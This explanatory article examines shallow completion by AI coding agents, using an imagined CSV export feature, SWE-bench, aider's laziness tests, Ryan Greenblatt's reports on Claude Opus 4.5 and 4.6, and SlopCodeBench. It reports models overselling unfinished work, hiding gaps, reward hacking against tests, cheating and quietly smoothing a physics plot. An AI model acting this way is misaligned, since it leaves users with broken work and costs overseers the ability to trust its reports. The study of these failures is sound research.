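# Shallow completion in code written by language models

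## How coding agents build features, and how their work is checked

Language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now write whole features of computer programs. A recurring complaint is shallow completion, in which the model delivers as finished a feature that works in the shown case (the situation that a request, example or demonstration displays directly) but lacks behaviour that the person asking would reasonably expect. Much of the missing behaviour comes under unstated requirements, which the request does not mention but a competent developer would know to meet. How often shallow completion happens, and why, depends a good deal on how these systems produce code and on who or what checks it.

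### The agent loop

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it declares the task done. The model only takes in and produces text. A surrounding program, called the harness, supplies its tools, instructions and stopping rules. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, uses "harness" in this sense. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness OpenAI built for its agent, Codex.

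Suppose a developer at an online shop asks such an agent to "add a button that exports my orders as a CSV file". CSV (comma-separated values) is a plain text format for tables, with one row per line and commas between the columns. According to Bolin, the harness first puts the request into a prompt, together with general instructions, a list of tools and a few facts about the environment, such as the current folder. The model responds with either a message for the user or a tool call, which is an instruction for the harness to carry out. The first call would probably search the project for the word "orders". The harness runs the search, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. Further calls open the files it found, change some of them and run the project's tests, and the harness adds each result to the next prompt. One request can lead to hundreds of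 calls. When the model produces a message with no tool call, perhaps "I added an export button to the orders page", the harness returns control to the developer.

Nothing in this basic loop measures completeness. The harness ends the loop when the model outputs a message instead of a tool call, regardless of the quality of the export. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide for users of Claude Code, the model stops work on an ordinary request when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. In the guide's example, which is similar to the export button, a user asks for a like button. The agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works", and the user then checks it by hand.

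Users can write standing instructions that require the agent to click a new button in a real browser, and look for errors there, before it reports success. They can also set an explicit goal. A second model then compares the work with that goal each time the first one tries to stop. Anthropic recommends goals that a machine can count, such as the number of passing tests. Because a prompt has a maximum length, the harness eventually replaces the older part of a long session with a summary. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost, so the agent can miss a requirement even if the developer stated it.

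### Tests, pull requests and review

An automatic test is a short piece of code that runs part of a program and compares the result with an expected one. A test of the export might create two orders, call the export function and check that the file has three lines, one for the headings and one for each order. Developers collect tests into suites and run the whole suite after a change, because changing one part of a program often breaks another. A suite checks only the cases its writers thought of. If no order in the tests has a comma in its product name, the suite passes whether or not the code handles commas.

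Researchers also use tests to score agents. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark, consists of problems that the developers of open-source Python projects have already solved. According to OpenAI's introduction to SWE-bench Verified, a curated version, each problem has two kinds of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the developers' solution is added. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after that solution, so a failure reveals damage to existing functions. The agent receives the problem description and the project's files but not the tests, which researchers therefore call hidden tests.

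Hidden tests make it harder to write code that merely fits the checks, but they can be unfair when they check requirements that were never stated. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit by experienced engineers of 138 problems that the model o3 did not consistently solve. The engineers found material faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these problems, a figure that applies only to this hard subset and not to the whole benchmark. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required specific implementation details, such as a function name that the description never gave. In 18.8%, they checked for functionality that the description did not mention. OpenAI counts such tests as defects, which is fair for its examples, because no developer could guess from a report of one fault that the tests would cover two others.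 But a competent developer would think of handling commas in an export without being told. If a benchmark's makers remove every test of unmentioned behaviour, they will also remove some tests of this kind, and its scores will be a poor measure of how well models meet unstated requirements.

In ordinary projects, a change usually arrives as a pull request, a proposal that shows the altered lines beside the old ones. The maintainers, who are responsible for the project's main code, read the change, ask for corrections, and merge or reject it. They can look for faults that tests seldom catch, such as a new function that repeats an old one or a solution that nobody will want to maintain. A change is mergeable if it is good enough for them to accept. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) presented an agent that writes features and proposes pull requests on its own, typically within 1 to 30 minutes.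 The announcement also said it "remains essential" for users to review all of the agent's code by hand before integrating it.

Tests are also used to train the models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the verifier is often a test suite. A training task in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026), for example, consists of a description, an environment in which the project runs, and fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. *SWE-Master* (2026) gives the usual rule, in which the reward is 1 if the changed code passes every test in the suite and 0 otherwise. An attempt that passes 39 of 40 tests therefore gets the same reward as one that changes nothing. *SWE-Universe* (2026) uses a pass/fail signal directly as the reward and applies the method to the flagship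 model Qwen3-Max-Thinking. *CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe, but objects that it erases the differences between partly correct attempts. The argument that training itself encourages shallow work starts from the fact that behaviour no test checks cannot affect the reward.

### One request, twenty behaviours

The shop in the example and its code are imaginary. Its "My orders" page lists a customer's purchases, twenty per screen. The developer tries the new button on a test account with three orders, all in euros and with plain English product names. The shop already has code elsewhere that exports invoices as CSV files. The table compares twenty behaviours of a good version with a plausible shallow version. Several rows cover edge cases, which are unusual but possible inputs or situations, such as an empty list or a very large file.

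| | A good version | In the request? | The shallow version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The page has an export button | Stated | Yes |
| 2 | A click downloads a file | Stated | Yes |
| 3 | The file is a CSV with one row for each order | Stated | Yes |
| 4 | The columns match those on the page, under headings | Shown | Yes |
| 5 | The file covers all the customer's orders, beyond the twenty on screen | Unstated | Yes |
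| 6 | Commas, quotation marks and line breaks inside a field stay in that field | Unstated | No: a comma in a product name pushes the rest of the row one column to the right |
| 7 | Greek, Arabic or Chinese names stay legible in a spreadsheet program | Unstated | No: some programs display garbled symbols |
| 8 | A field that begins with an equals sign remains text | Unstated | No: a spreadsheet program may run it as a formula |
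| 9 | A customer without orders gets an empty table or a clear message | Unstated | No: the code takes its headings from the first order, and crashes |
| 10 | A customer with 50,000 orders gets a file | Unstated | No: the server runs out of time |
| 11 | The server releases only the signed-in customer's own orders | Unstated | No: a different customer number in the link brings up a different customer's orders |
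| 12 | Refunds appear as refunds | Unstated | No: a refunded order looks like a sale |
| 13 | Dates follow the customer's time zone, as on the page | Unstated | No: an evening order can carry the next day's date |
| 14 | Amounts carry their currency | Unstated | No: euros and dollars are bare numbers |
| 15 | A progress sign appears while the server prepares the file | Unstated | No: the page does not change |
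| 16 | A second click does not start a second export | Unstated | No: each click starts another |
| 17 | A failure produces a message that helps the customer | Unstated | No: the error goes to the developers' log only |
| 18 | The button works from the keyboard and with a screen reader | Unstated | No: it responds only to a mouse |
| 19 | The feature uses the shop's existing export code | Unstated | No: the project now has two CSV writers |
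| 20 | Tests cover the feature, edge cases included | Unstated | No: one test, with three plain orders |

The shallow version has five of the twenty behaviours, and the fifth takes almost no extra work because the simplest database query returns all of a customer's orders. On the test account, its file is as good as the good version's. The omissions are also less independent than they look in the table. If the invoice export already handles commas, foreign scripts and formulas, an agent that reuses it (row 19) also gets rows 6 to 8, while an agent that writes its own export has to think of each one.

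Some of the entries are debatable. The word "my" in the request arguably covers row 11, although the request does not mention a check on the server. A shop that sells only in euros does not need row 14.

Several of the rows match failures found in real agent output. Columbia DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, built more than 15 applications with five coding tools, in tests that ran up to November 2025, and sorted hundreds of failures into nine patterns. In a journal application, the server failed after the user clicked "Generate AI Summary". The agent's code caught the error and wrote it to the developer console, where ordinary users do not look, and the page kept displaying "Generating…" (in effect, rows 15 and 17). The group also describes an agent that duplicated setup code in two functions instead of using a shared helper, and an agent that failed to separate regular users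 from administrators and so exposed private material. The work shows that such omissions occur in software that otherwise runs, but it gives no rates, and no human developers built the same applications for comparison.

### From placeholders to thin features

Users complained about unfinished work before the present agents existed. In late 2023, GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, often wrote a comment such as "…add logic here…" where the code should have been. Griffin (2023), in *ChatGPT users complain the AI is getting lazy and sassy*, reported that a user who asked for code might get only a little of it, with an instruction to fill in the rest. "Lazy" became the common word for this. On December 8 the ChatGPT account on X acknowledged the complaints, in posts that Search Engine Roundtable reproduced. It said that OpenAI had not updated the model since November 11 and that the behaviour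 was not intentional. It added that perhaps only a subset of prompts gave worse results, which would make the pattern slow to notice.

Some of the few measurements from that period come from aider, an open-source program that lets a language model edit a project's files. The benchmark in aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* has 89 tasks, each of which requires the model to move a long function within a large Python file. A script then checks, among other things, that the function is about as long as before, so replacing its code with a comment fails the task. GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks and left such "lazy comments" in 12. When the model had to write its changes as unified diffs, a format that programmers' tools use to record changes line by line, it passed 61% and left lazy comments in 4. The drop of eight tasks with lazy comments can't explain most of the gain of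 some 36 passed tasks. But the same model left out less code when only the required format changed, which counts against the idea that it was unable to write the missing lines. Promising the model a $2,000 tip, or claiming that the user had no hands, made the scores worse.

OpenAI responded on January 25, 2024 with *New embedding models and API updates* (2024), which announced a version of GPT-4 Turbo that completed tasks like code generation more thoroughly and was "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". Fortune (2024) reported that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote in early February that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy". In outside tests described in aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version*, the new model did worse than its predecessor with unified diffs. It did better only in the older notation, and even there it did worse than either model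 did with diffs. In April aider (2024) found the next release, GPT-4 Turbo with Vision, much more prone to lazy coding than both. These results come from one program's tests of one narrow kind of task, but they do not support the view that the January update solved the problem.

A placeholder of this sort doesn't last long in an agent loop, because the agent runs the code, the gap usually makes something fail, and the failure becomes part of the next prompt. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the first Codex, to run tests repeatedly until they pass. The remaining complaints are about features that run. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, on John D. Cook's blog, is one user's account of working with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, in which the agent commonly wrote two to three times more code than necessary and reinvented similar helper functions in one module after another. In one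 session it took half an hour to produce a few hundred lines and four hours to shorten and simplify them. A post on Gabe Orlanski's blog calls agents "exceptionally lazy" because, when a problem grows, they copy and paste snippets instead of reorganising the code. That is nearly the opposite of what the word meant in 2023, when a lazy model was one that wrote too little. Columbia DAPLab found that agents often produce "code that convinces us it works because it runs", with just enough error handling for the application to run from end to end without a crash.

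## What shallow completion is, and what it is not

A feature is a case of shallow completion when it works in the case shown, lacks behaviour that the requester would reasonably expect, and is presented as finished. The thin CSV export meets all three conditions. The file for the test account is correct, a comma in a product name would break it, and the agent reports only that it has added an export button. A feature that doesn't meet all three conditions is not a case of shallow completion. If the export failed on the first click, the developer would soon notice. If it lacked nothing the developer expected, it would just be a small feature. If the agent listed the gaps when handing it over, the developer could decide which of them matter.

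### Prototypes, admissions and bloat

What a requester can reasonably expect depends on the purpose of the request. Suppose the developer had asked for "a rough export button for tomorrow's demo, which we'll throw away afterwards". The same code would be adequate, since the demo doesn't need to handle refunds or 50,000 orders. But even a prototype has to meet some expectations. If the demo runs on the shop's live server, an export that releases other customers' orders is still a failure, because asking for rough code doesn't mean accepting a privacy breach. If the shop later offers the prototype to its customers, that doesn't make the agent's work shallow, because the shop has changed the purpose.

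Suppose the agent writes, "The export works for ordinary accounts. Very large ones will probably time out, and I have not dealt with that." This is not shallow completion with respect to large accounts, though it may still be poor work if the agent had no good reason to leave them out. The admission covers only the gap it names, so a silent failure on commas in the same feature is still shallow completion. The admission must also be clear enough to inform the reader. If the ninth of twelve bullet points said "Optimised for typical order volumes", it would refer to the same gap, but a developer who trusted the message would not learn that some customers get no file.

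Shallow completion isn't defined by the amount of code. An agent could write 600 lines, with a settings panel, a preview and a choice of three separators, and the export could still crash for a customer without orders. The user on John D. Cook's blog who complained of two to three times more code than necessary may have had complete features or incomplete ones. In *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card (the report on tests that a developer publishes with a model), Zvi Mowshowitz relays the company's explanation that some results in biology were weak because the model spent effort on unproductive checks of its own work, misjudged the scope of tasks and over-engineered them. A model can put this kind of effort into one part of a feature and still leave another part incomplete.

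### Bugs, cheating and other neighbours

Several other failures resemble shallow completion from the outside. The table gives a variant of the export for each.

| Failure | The CSV export | How it differs from shallow completion |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | The code puts quotation marks around fields that contain commas, but by mistake skips the last column | The agent provided for the situation and got it wrong |
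| Ambiguous request | The customer has filtered the page to show only March, and the file covers the whole year | Competent developers could disagree about which of the two the request meant |
| Reward hacking | The agent finds a test with two orders and writes code that always outputs the text this test expects | The test passes, but the export works for no real customer |
| Overselling | The agent reports a successful trial with 50,000 orders, and ran no such trial | The fault lies in the report, whatever the state of the code |
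| Stopping early | The button appears on the page, but the agent ends the session before it writes the server code behind it | The shown case fails too |
| Inability | The developer explains that large accounts time out and allows several attempts, all of which fail | The agent can't supply the behaviour even on request |

The line between a bug and an omission is not sharp. If the program crashes for a customer with no orders, the customer will call it a bug, and the developer will probably file it as one. The distinction is still useful for repair. A wrongly quoted column needs one correction, but a developer who finds that the agent never handled commas has reason to check non-Latin text, formulas and accounts with no orders too.

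Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a gap between the verifier and what the requester wanted. It is a current problem, separate from shallow completion. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often in software tasks than any other publicly available model METR had tested in the same set-up. That finding doesn't measure how complete the model's honest work is. A shallow export involves no trick, and it produces a correct file for every customer who has only ordinary orders. If a weak test suite is the only check, though, the hacked export, the shallow one and the good one all pass.

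Overselling often accompanies shallow completion, but the definition doesn't require it. The message "I added an export button to the orders page" is true, but it is a shallow handover because any developer would take it to mean that the button is ready for customers.

### Whose fault is a short request?

The request in the example has eleven words and doesn't mention refunds or screen readers. An agent that delivers a button, a download and a row for each order has done what the developer asked, and on this view the developer is responsible for whatever the request left out. The objection is also practical, because every extra behaviour adds code to review and maintain. Someone who wanted a quick button may not want a progress indicator, a queue for large files and a new set of tests.

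The usual answer is that people can't write complete requests for each other either. They rely on what a competent developer would infer from the request, the project and the ordinary uses of such a feature. A behaviour is therefore an unstated requirement if a competent developer who knew the project would predict, without asking, that the requester wants it. Handling commas in product names clearly meets this standard, because mishandled commas shift the table's columns. So does checking whose orders the server releases. The agent can also work out the right time zone, because the orders page already converts dates and the agent has to read that page's code to add the button.

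This answer does not work for everything in the example. Competent developers disagree about progress signs, and keyboard access may be a legal duty for one shop, a house rule at another and an afterthought at a third. A researcher who scores every such absence as a failure is partly measuring their own taste. The standard also fails when the relevant knowledge is outside the project. Somebody who has worked at the shop for a year may know that its accountant's program rejects currency signs, but an agent can't infer this from the code alone. The agent can still ask, because the harness returns control to the developer after a question just as it does after a final report. Many working developers also fall short of the "competent" standard when they are in a hurry, and the only way to find out whether agents fall further short is to have people build the same features.

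An agent is still at fault if it leaves out something the developer did ask for. Anthropic wrote in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that previous models "interpreted instructions loosely or skipped parts entirely", while the new one takes instructions literally, and it advised users to adjust their prompts. Literal reading should help with stated requirements. It does not help with unstated ones like the comma, and may even make them harder to meet, because a model that reads "add a button" literally has less reason to consider what the request leaves unsaid.

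### Greenblatt's account of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which includes a long first-hand description of incomplete work. A model is misaligned, roughly, when it pursues something other than what its developers and users want. Greenblatt uses the word in "a mundane behavioral sense". The models he worked with oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished.

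On large tasks with loose specifications, Opus 4.5 "pretty consistently" left out part of what Greenblatt had told it to do and then declared the task complete. Its final messages tended to contain a long list of things done, sometimes with check marks, and either omitted the gaps or played them down. It was most likely to skip the trickier parts, where a program could not easily check the result. In a small research project to reproduce a published paper, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so, although Greenblatt had told it to be thorough. In another job, it ran a script to set up new machines and said the task was done even though the script had printed errors. Greenblatt discovered the failure when he tried to use the machines. This case is overselling, since the model had not shown any case that worked.

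Greenblatt's most detailed example is a refactoring, a reorganisation of existing code. He wanted Opus 4.5 to make a Python project asynchronous, so that it could do other work while waiting for slow operations, and to make it interruptible at various points. The model wrote a plan that listed the changes and called for tests. It then added asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. It did not make the program interruptible, and it tested nothing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" and said the old versions remained "for backward compatibility".

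A quick spot check showed that the code did not work. When Greenblatt asked how the code worked, the model did not mention the missing parts. When he asked whether it had implemented the refactoring, it answered that it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions and use the new ones everywhere. It did part of this, again without reporting what it had left undone, and he had to ask several more times whether it had completed everything.

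This is a borderline case of shallow completion. The passing tests made the job look finished, much of the expected behaviour was missing, and the agent handed the work over as done. But the working code was the old program, so the example is also close to stopping early. Under-specification doesn't excuse the omissions in this job, because the model's own plan included both the missing conversion and tests.

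When Greenblatt asked "did you complete the full instructions?" after a model had left work unfinished, it usually replied at once that it had not. He thinks it's good that the model doesn't lie, but finds it worrying that the model may "at some level" have had this information when it declared the task finished. The question itself may also lead the model to say no. Greenblatt mentions that the models sometimes took a request to review something for issues as a hint that there was one, and in one session the model repeatedly asked him where the issue was when none existed. The admission would be stronger evidence that the model had the information earlier if it reliably answered yes to the same question after completing a task.

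He proposes the name "apparent-success-seeking" for a model's general tendency, across many kinds of task, to do whatever makes it appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He calls the idea speculative. He has in mind a jumble of habits that did well in training, together with something like motivated reasoning, rather than a coherent hidden goal or deliberate sabotage.

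Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5. Greenblatt attributes most of this to its larger context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, which grew from 200,000 tokens (word fragments) to a million. The problem usually began after a lot of work, and the larger window delayed it. Yet he saw much more brazen cheating from Opus 4.6, on some kinds of task "well over 50%" of the time. His work had shifted towards tasks where cheating is more likely at about the time the new model came out, so the comparison is rough. If it holds, a model can become better at completing tasks and less honest with its verifier at the same time, which is a good reason to measure the two separately.

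Greenblatt says his use of these models is unusual. He often gives them very difficult, hard-to-check jobs outside typical software engineering and lets them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects fewer such problems when a developer works closely with the agent on ordinary programming. Some people told him that sloppiness and overselling were less bad in OpenAI's Codex. He gives no rate for incomplete work, and most of the jobs he describes are far larger than an export button, so his post is better evidence that the behaviour exists than of how often a developer will encounter it.

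### Cannot or does not

Greenblatt says that for many of his examples it is unclear how much is due to misalignment and how much to limited skill. Readers discussed this question in the comments on his post. One of them, who works at an AI company and sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned", accepted the observations and had come to think the problem was more common than they had previously believed. But the employee put "misaligned" in quotation marks. In this view, the models follow learned rules of thumb that misrepresent their work, but they do so without strategy or persistence and generally admit mistakes when asked. That makes the failure easier to detect and less alarming than deliberate subversion of a model's overseers.

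Zvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, is harsher about failures that Anthropic described in its report on that model. He calls them "rather serious alignment failures" even without a universal goal behind them, and says that in several cases an employer would have to fire a person who did the same. Another commenter on Greenblatt's post, Wei Dai, worried more about models that try but aren't good enough. Their solutions may look right to people and to the model itself, and could be a more serious problem than the work of a model that doesn't try very hard, which leaves traces that users notice. Greenblatt replied to a different reader that what we have today is "somewhere in between".

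For the export, the simplest test is to ask the same model for the missing part. A programmer in the same comments had in effect done this many times with Opus 4.6. The model would correctly identify the proper solution to a structural problem, say it was too large or too much work, and apply a patch instead. When the programmer made it undo the patch, it implemented the proper solution, usually in less time than the patch had taken. The model could clearly do the work but hadn't done it. The same programmer had never seen the model finish a refactoring that touched more than about 100 places in the code, or admit that it hadn't finished. That could equally be a limit of skill, combined with a misleading report.

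Asking for the missing part by name gives away part of the answer. If the developer writes "handle commas in product names" and the model succeeds, the developer learns that it can write the code but not whether it would have thought of commas. A better test is to ask, without hints, what could go wrong with the export. If the model lists commas, empty accounts and large accounts, but its own export handles none of them, it had the knowledge and did not apply it. If it leaves them out, the problem is at least partly a lack of competence. Greenblatt describes a similar case, in which a model showed him a neatly formatted sample from a dataset without mentioning that the questions accidentally contained an intermediate step of the answer. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately pointed out the flaw.

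Changes that add no information about the task are useful for the same reason. In aider's benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo left out less code when only the required format changed. One commenter found that Claude's bad behaviour clustered after setbacks, and that presenting failing tests as valuable diagnostic feedback and praising incremental progress helped. The comment includes no figures, but the claim would be easy to test by running the same tasks with and without the encouragement. Greenblatt often saw Opus 4.5 finish just before it ran out of context, which is harder to interpret. The model may have learned to wrap up in time, or it may work less well with that much text in context.

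If limited skill were the whole explanation, we would expect models to sometimes undersell good work. But Greenblatt "virtually never" saw a model say that it was unsure whether it had done a good job. This fits apparent-success-seeking, though a merely overconfident model would produce the same one-sided reports. Evidence from inside the model could help distinguish the two. Zvi lists findings from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, including cases in which the model internally represented some of its fabrications as fabrications, and others in which it considered what a grader would or would not care about. Overconfidence doesn't explain those cases, but his list doesn't give their frequency.

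A model's answers about its own work are not a reliable guide either. Asking directly can reveal an omission, as it did with the refactoring, but the work may still be incomplete when the model reports no problems. A comment on Greenblatt's post quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who used Claude to write a research paper. He asked Claude to double-check for mistakes until it found no more. He then found that it had dropped one component of the uncertainty in a plot because that component looked too large, and had smoothed the curve.

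An export that breaks when a product name contains a comma is shallow whether or not the model could have foreseen the comma, because the customer gets a broken file either way. The remedy depends on which is true. A model that can't foresee the comma needs more skill or a more detailed request, while one that can foresee it but doesn't act on it may respond to different instructions, checks or rewards. The programmer's patches and the dataset are fair evidence that some omissions are of the second kind, but they come from two users' recollections and don't show what share of omissions are.

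### Forecasts and newer models

Greenblatt expected the behaviour to improve. He gave about a 70% chance that within a year, by April 2027, it would be greatly reduced or at least no longer among the top few obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone. He was more confident that models would stop quitting without good reason than that they would stop overselling. He also thought it very likely that similar problems would persist in work that even experts find hard to judge.

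Opus 4.7 came out within days of the post. Anthropic said that it "devises ways to verify its own outputs before reporting back", and one of Greenblatt's commenters who had used it confirmed that it was less prone to solving only part of the work. When it announced the next version, Opus 4.8, Anthropic acknowledged that AI models sometimes claim progress "despite the evidence being thin" and reported that Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than Opus 4.7 to leave flaws in its own code unmentioned. According to Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, Anthropic's June 2026 system card put the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6% for Fable 5.

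These measurements come from the models' own developer, and the figures for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 concern a model's statements about its code. If an agent built the same thin export as before but listed the gaps, it would do better on both measures and the developer using it would be better off, but the export would be no more complete.

The results for later models are mixed. According to Zvi, Opus 5 was the first model to consistently avoid being fooled by a test called Lazy Investigation, but the same system card reports problems with overconfidence and unsupported claims. Anthropic revised its assessment after its model Mythos 5 reviewed a draft and wrote that the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and then retracted them. Zvi also warns against equating high scores on automated tests with alignment. In September 2026 Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was slightly worse than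 Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, a measure that covers much besides unfinished work.

Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 also gave Greenblatt reason to be cautious about such scores, because they had led him to expect better behaviour than he found. He sees the problem mostly on tasks near the limit of what a model can do. That limit rises with each release, so a fixed set of test tasks gets easier and scores rise even if models behave no better on tasks at their new limit. His forecast is about tasks that are as hard for next year's models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and none of the published figures cover such tasks.

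## What is missing when agents build from a specification

An agent's own report can't show how complete its code is. A better measure needs a written specification, a program that an agent builds from it, and tests that the agent can't read. In *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 36 programming problems of this kind and tested the programs at 196 points as they grew. At 66.8% of those points, GPT-5.5 passed every test of behaviour that the specification had mentioned or shown. It passed all the tests of the new feature, including those for errors and less obvious inputs, at 28.1% of points, and every test, old and new, at 14.8%. No other model scored higher on either of the last two measures.

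### Programs that grow in stages

Each problem has three to eight stages, called checkpoints. One problem asks for a program that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the program has to find exact text and simple patterns in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic corrections, and finally Go, Rust and Java. The agent starts in an empty folder and receives one specification at a time. At every later checkpoint it has its own earlier files but no record of the conversation in which it wrote them. If it scattered rules about Python throughout the program at the start, it has a lot to rewrite when a later checkpoint adds other languages.

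The specifications define the program's inputs and outputs and include examples, but leave its internal structure to the agent. The standard prompt tells the agent to write a program that "100% solves the specification". The agent never sees the tests or their results.

The tests come in four kinds. Core tests cover behaviour that the specification mentions or shows. For the code search, a core test might run the example from the specification. Functionality tests check the same feature much more exhaustively. One might put a match after an accented letter, where a program that counts bytes instead of characters reports the wrong column. Error tests check how the feature behaves when something goes wrong, and one might supply a broken file of search rules. Regression tests repeat all the tests from earlier checkpoints.

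GPT-5.5 passed the core tests at 131 of the 196 checkpoints, all the non-regression tests at 55, and every test at 29. At 76 checkpoints, more than half of those where the core tests passed, the program did what the specification showed but failed another test of the same feature. At another 26, the new feature passed completely but an older test failed, because the agent had broken something or had never fixed an earlier fault. No model passed every checkpoint of any problem. Opus 4.6 has the highest core score in the results table, 67.3% (the paper's text lists Opus 4.5 as the highest, though it scored 57.7%), but it passed all the new tests at only 20.9% of checkpoints.

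Those 76 checkpoints come close to matching the definition of shallow completion, but they include ordinary bugs. An agent that tried to handle accented letters but miscounted them fails the same test as one that ignored them. At the first checkpoint, the pass rate across models was 80.1% for error tests and 62.7% for functionality tests. By the last checkpoint, the rates had fallen to 62.2% and 57.7%. Error handling is therefore not clearly the weakest part, but it seems to suffer more than the rest of the hidden behaviour as a program grows.

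### Does the scoring exaggerate the gap?

A checkpoint with one failed test counts the same as one where nothing works, which explains some of the gap between GPT-5.5's score of 66.8% on core tests and 28.1% on all tests. Suppose a checkpoint has ten core tests and 21 others, and an agent has a 96% chance of passing each one, independently of the rest. It will pass all ten core tests 66% of the time and all 31 tests 28% of the time, almost exactly GPT-5.5's scores, even though the extra tests are no harder than the core ones. The effect is smaller in practice because real failures cluster. For example, a program that can't handle an empty file may fail five tests for that one reason. Still, the gap alone doesn't prove that agents neglect hidden behaviour more than the behaviour in front of them. The 28.1% score does show that most of the features GPT-5.5 handed over had at least one fault.

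The 14.8% figure is a stricter measure still, because a single mistake at the second checkpoint can make every later one fail. The 28.1% figure is more useful for judging whether an agent finished the feature it was working on.

The scores describe difficult work, because Orlanski and colleagues discarded problems that leading agents could solve in one go. They also ran an agent on each checkpoint while writing the tests, to find ambiguous ones, and had a second author review every problem. But agents still have to infer some edge cases, and at least one rule about the order of results appears only in an example. A careful person might also miss one test in thirty, but no human developers solved the same problems under the same hidden tests, so it is unknown how much a competent developer would infer.

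Lack of time doesn't explain the faults, though. GPT-5.5 spent an average of six minutes per checkpoint, so even a problem with eight checkpoints would take 48 minutes, and the researchers allowed two hours for a run.

### Models after GPT-5.5

The benchmark's public leaderboard, Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, includes later models. Snorkel AI helps fund the research. The table shows a selection as of November 2026, with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 for comparison. The last column is the number of checkpoints at which the core tests passed but some other test of the new feature failed.

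| Model, with reasoning effort | Core tests | All new tests | Every test | Core passed, other new test failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, high | 67.3% | 20.9% | 9.7% | 91 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% | 87 |
| Opus 5.5, extra high | 71.9% | 27.6% | 12.8% | 87 |
| Fable 5.1, extra high | 72.4% | 27.6% | 13.3% | 88 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% | 76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% | 76 |
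| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% | 74 |

Each row is a single run, so a difference of three or four checkpoints means little. Newer models finish more features. Opus 5.5 at medium effort passed all the new tests at 17 more checkpoints than Opus 4.6. But the last column has barely changed, because newer models finish some features that older ones left half done and half-finish others that older ones didn't get as far with. Running Opus 5.5 at higher effort raised the cost per checkpoint from $0.99 to $4.17, but its scores were slightly lower.

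Among weaker models, the share of half-done work can grow with skill, because a model has to get the shown case right before its work can be shallow. On an earlier set of problems, Orlanski reported that Sonnet 4.5 passed the core tests at 35.5% of checkpoints and all the new tests at 12.9%, a difference of 22.6 points. For Opus 4.6, the scores were 53.8% and 21.5%, a difference of 32.3 points.

### Erosion and verbosity

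Tests of output can't detect that the shop's code has two CSV writers that do the same job. Orlanski and colleagues therefore measured the code's structure separately, in two ways.

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in overgrown functions. It starts from cyclomatic complexity (CC), which counts the independent paths through a function and is roughly one more than the number of decisions in it. Each function gets a mass that combines its complexity with its length in source lines of code (SLOC):

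mass = CC × √SLOC

erosion = mass of all functions with CC above 10 ÷ mass of all functions

An order export might have three functions. The first reads the orders and has a complexity of 3 and 16 lines, so its mass is 3 × √16 = 12. The second formats a row and has a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so its mass is 20. The third does everything else and has a complexity of 16 and 64 lines, so its mass is 128. Only the third is above the complexity limit, so erosion is 128 ÷ 160, or 0.8. If the developer splits it into four functions, each with a complexity of 5 or less, erosion falls to zero, although the program makes the same decisions as before.

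Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

verbosity = lines that a rule flags or that duplicate other code, each counted once ÷ all lines of code

The study used 137 rules to flag wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the code uses only once. Verbosity is the share of lines that are flagged, duplicated, or both. For example, if the rules flag 30 lines of a 200-line file and 50 lines are duplicates, with 10 lines in both groups, then 70 lines count and verbosity is 0.35.

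Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one of the worst cases, Opus 4.7 wrote a resource-management program whose main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, while its complexity rose from 13 to 92. At first, the function used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options. By the end, it used a hand-written loop with two nearly identical branches for each of seven options and no shared helper. Snorkel AI describes a more damaging habit in a problem based on a video game's manufacturing rules. Agents write a function at the first checkpoint, and the fifth specification explicitly tells them to use that calculation, but they often try to rewrite it from scratch and get it wrong.

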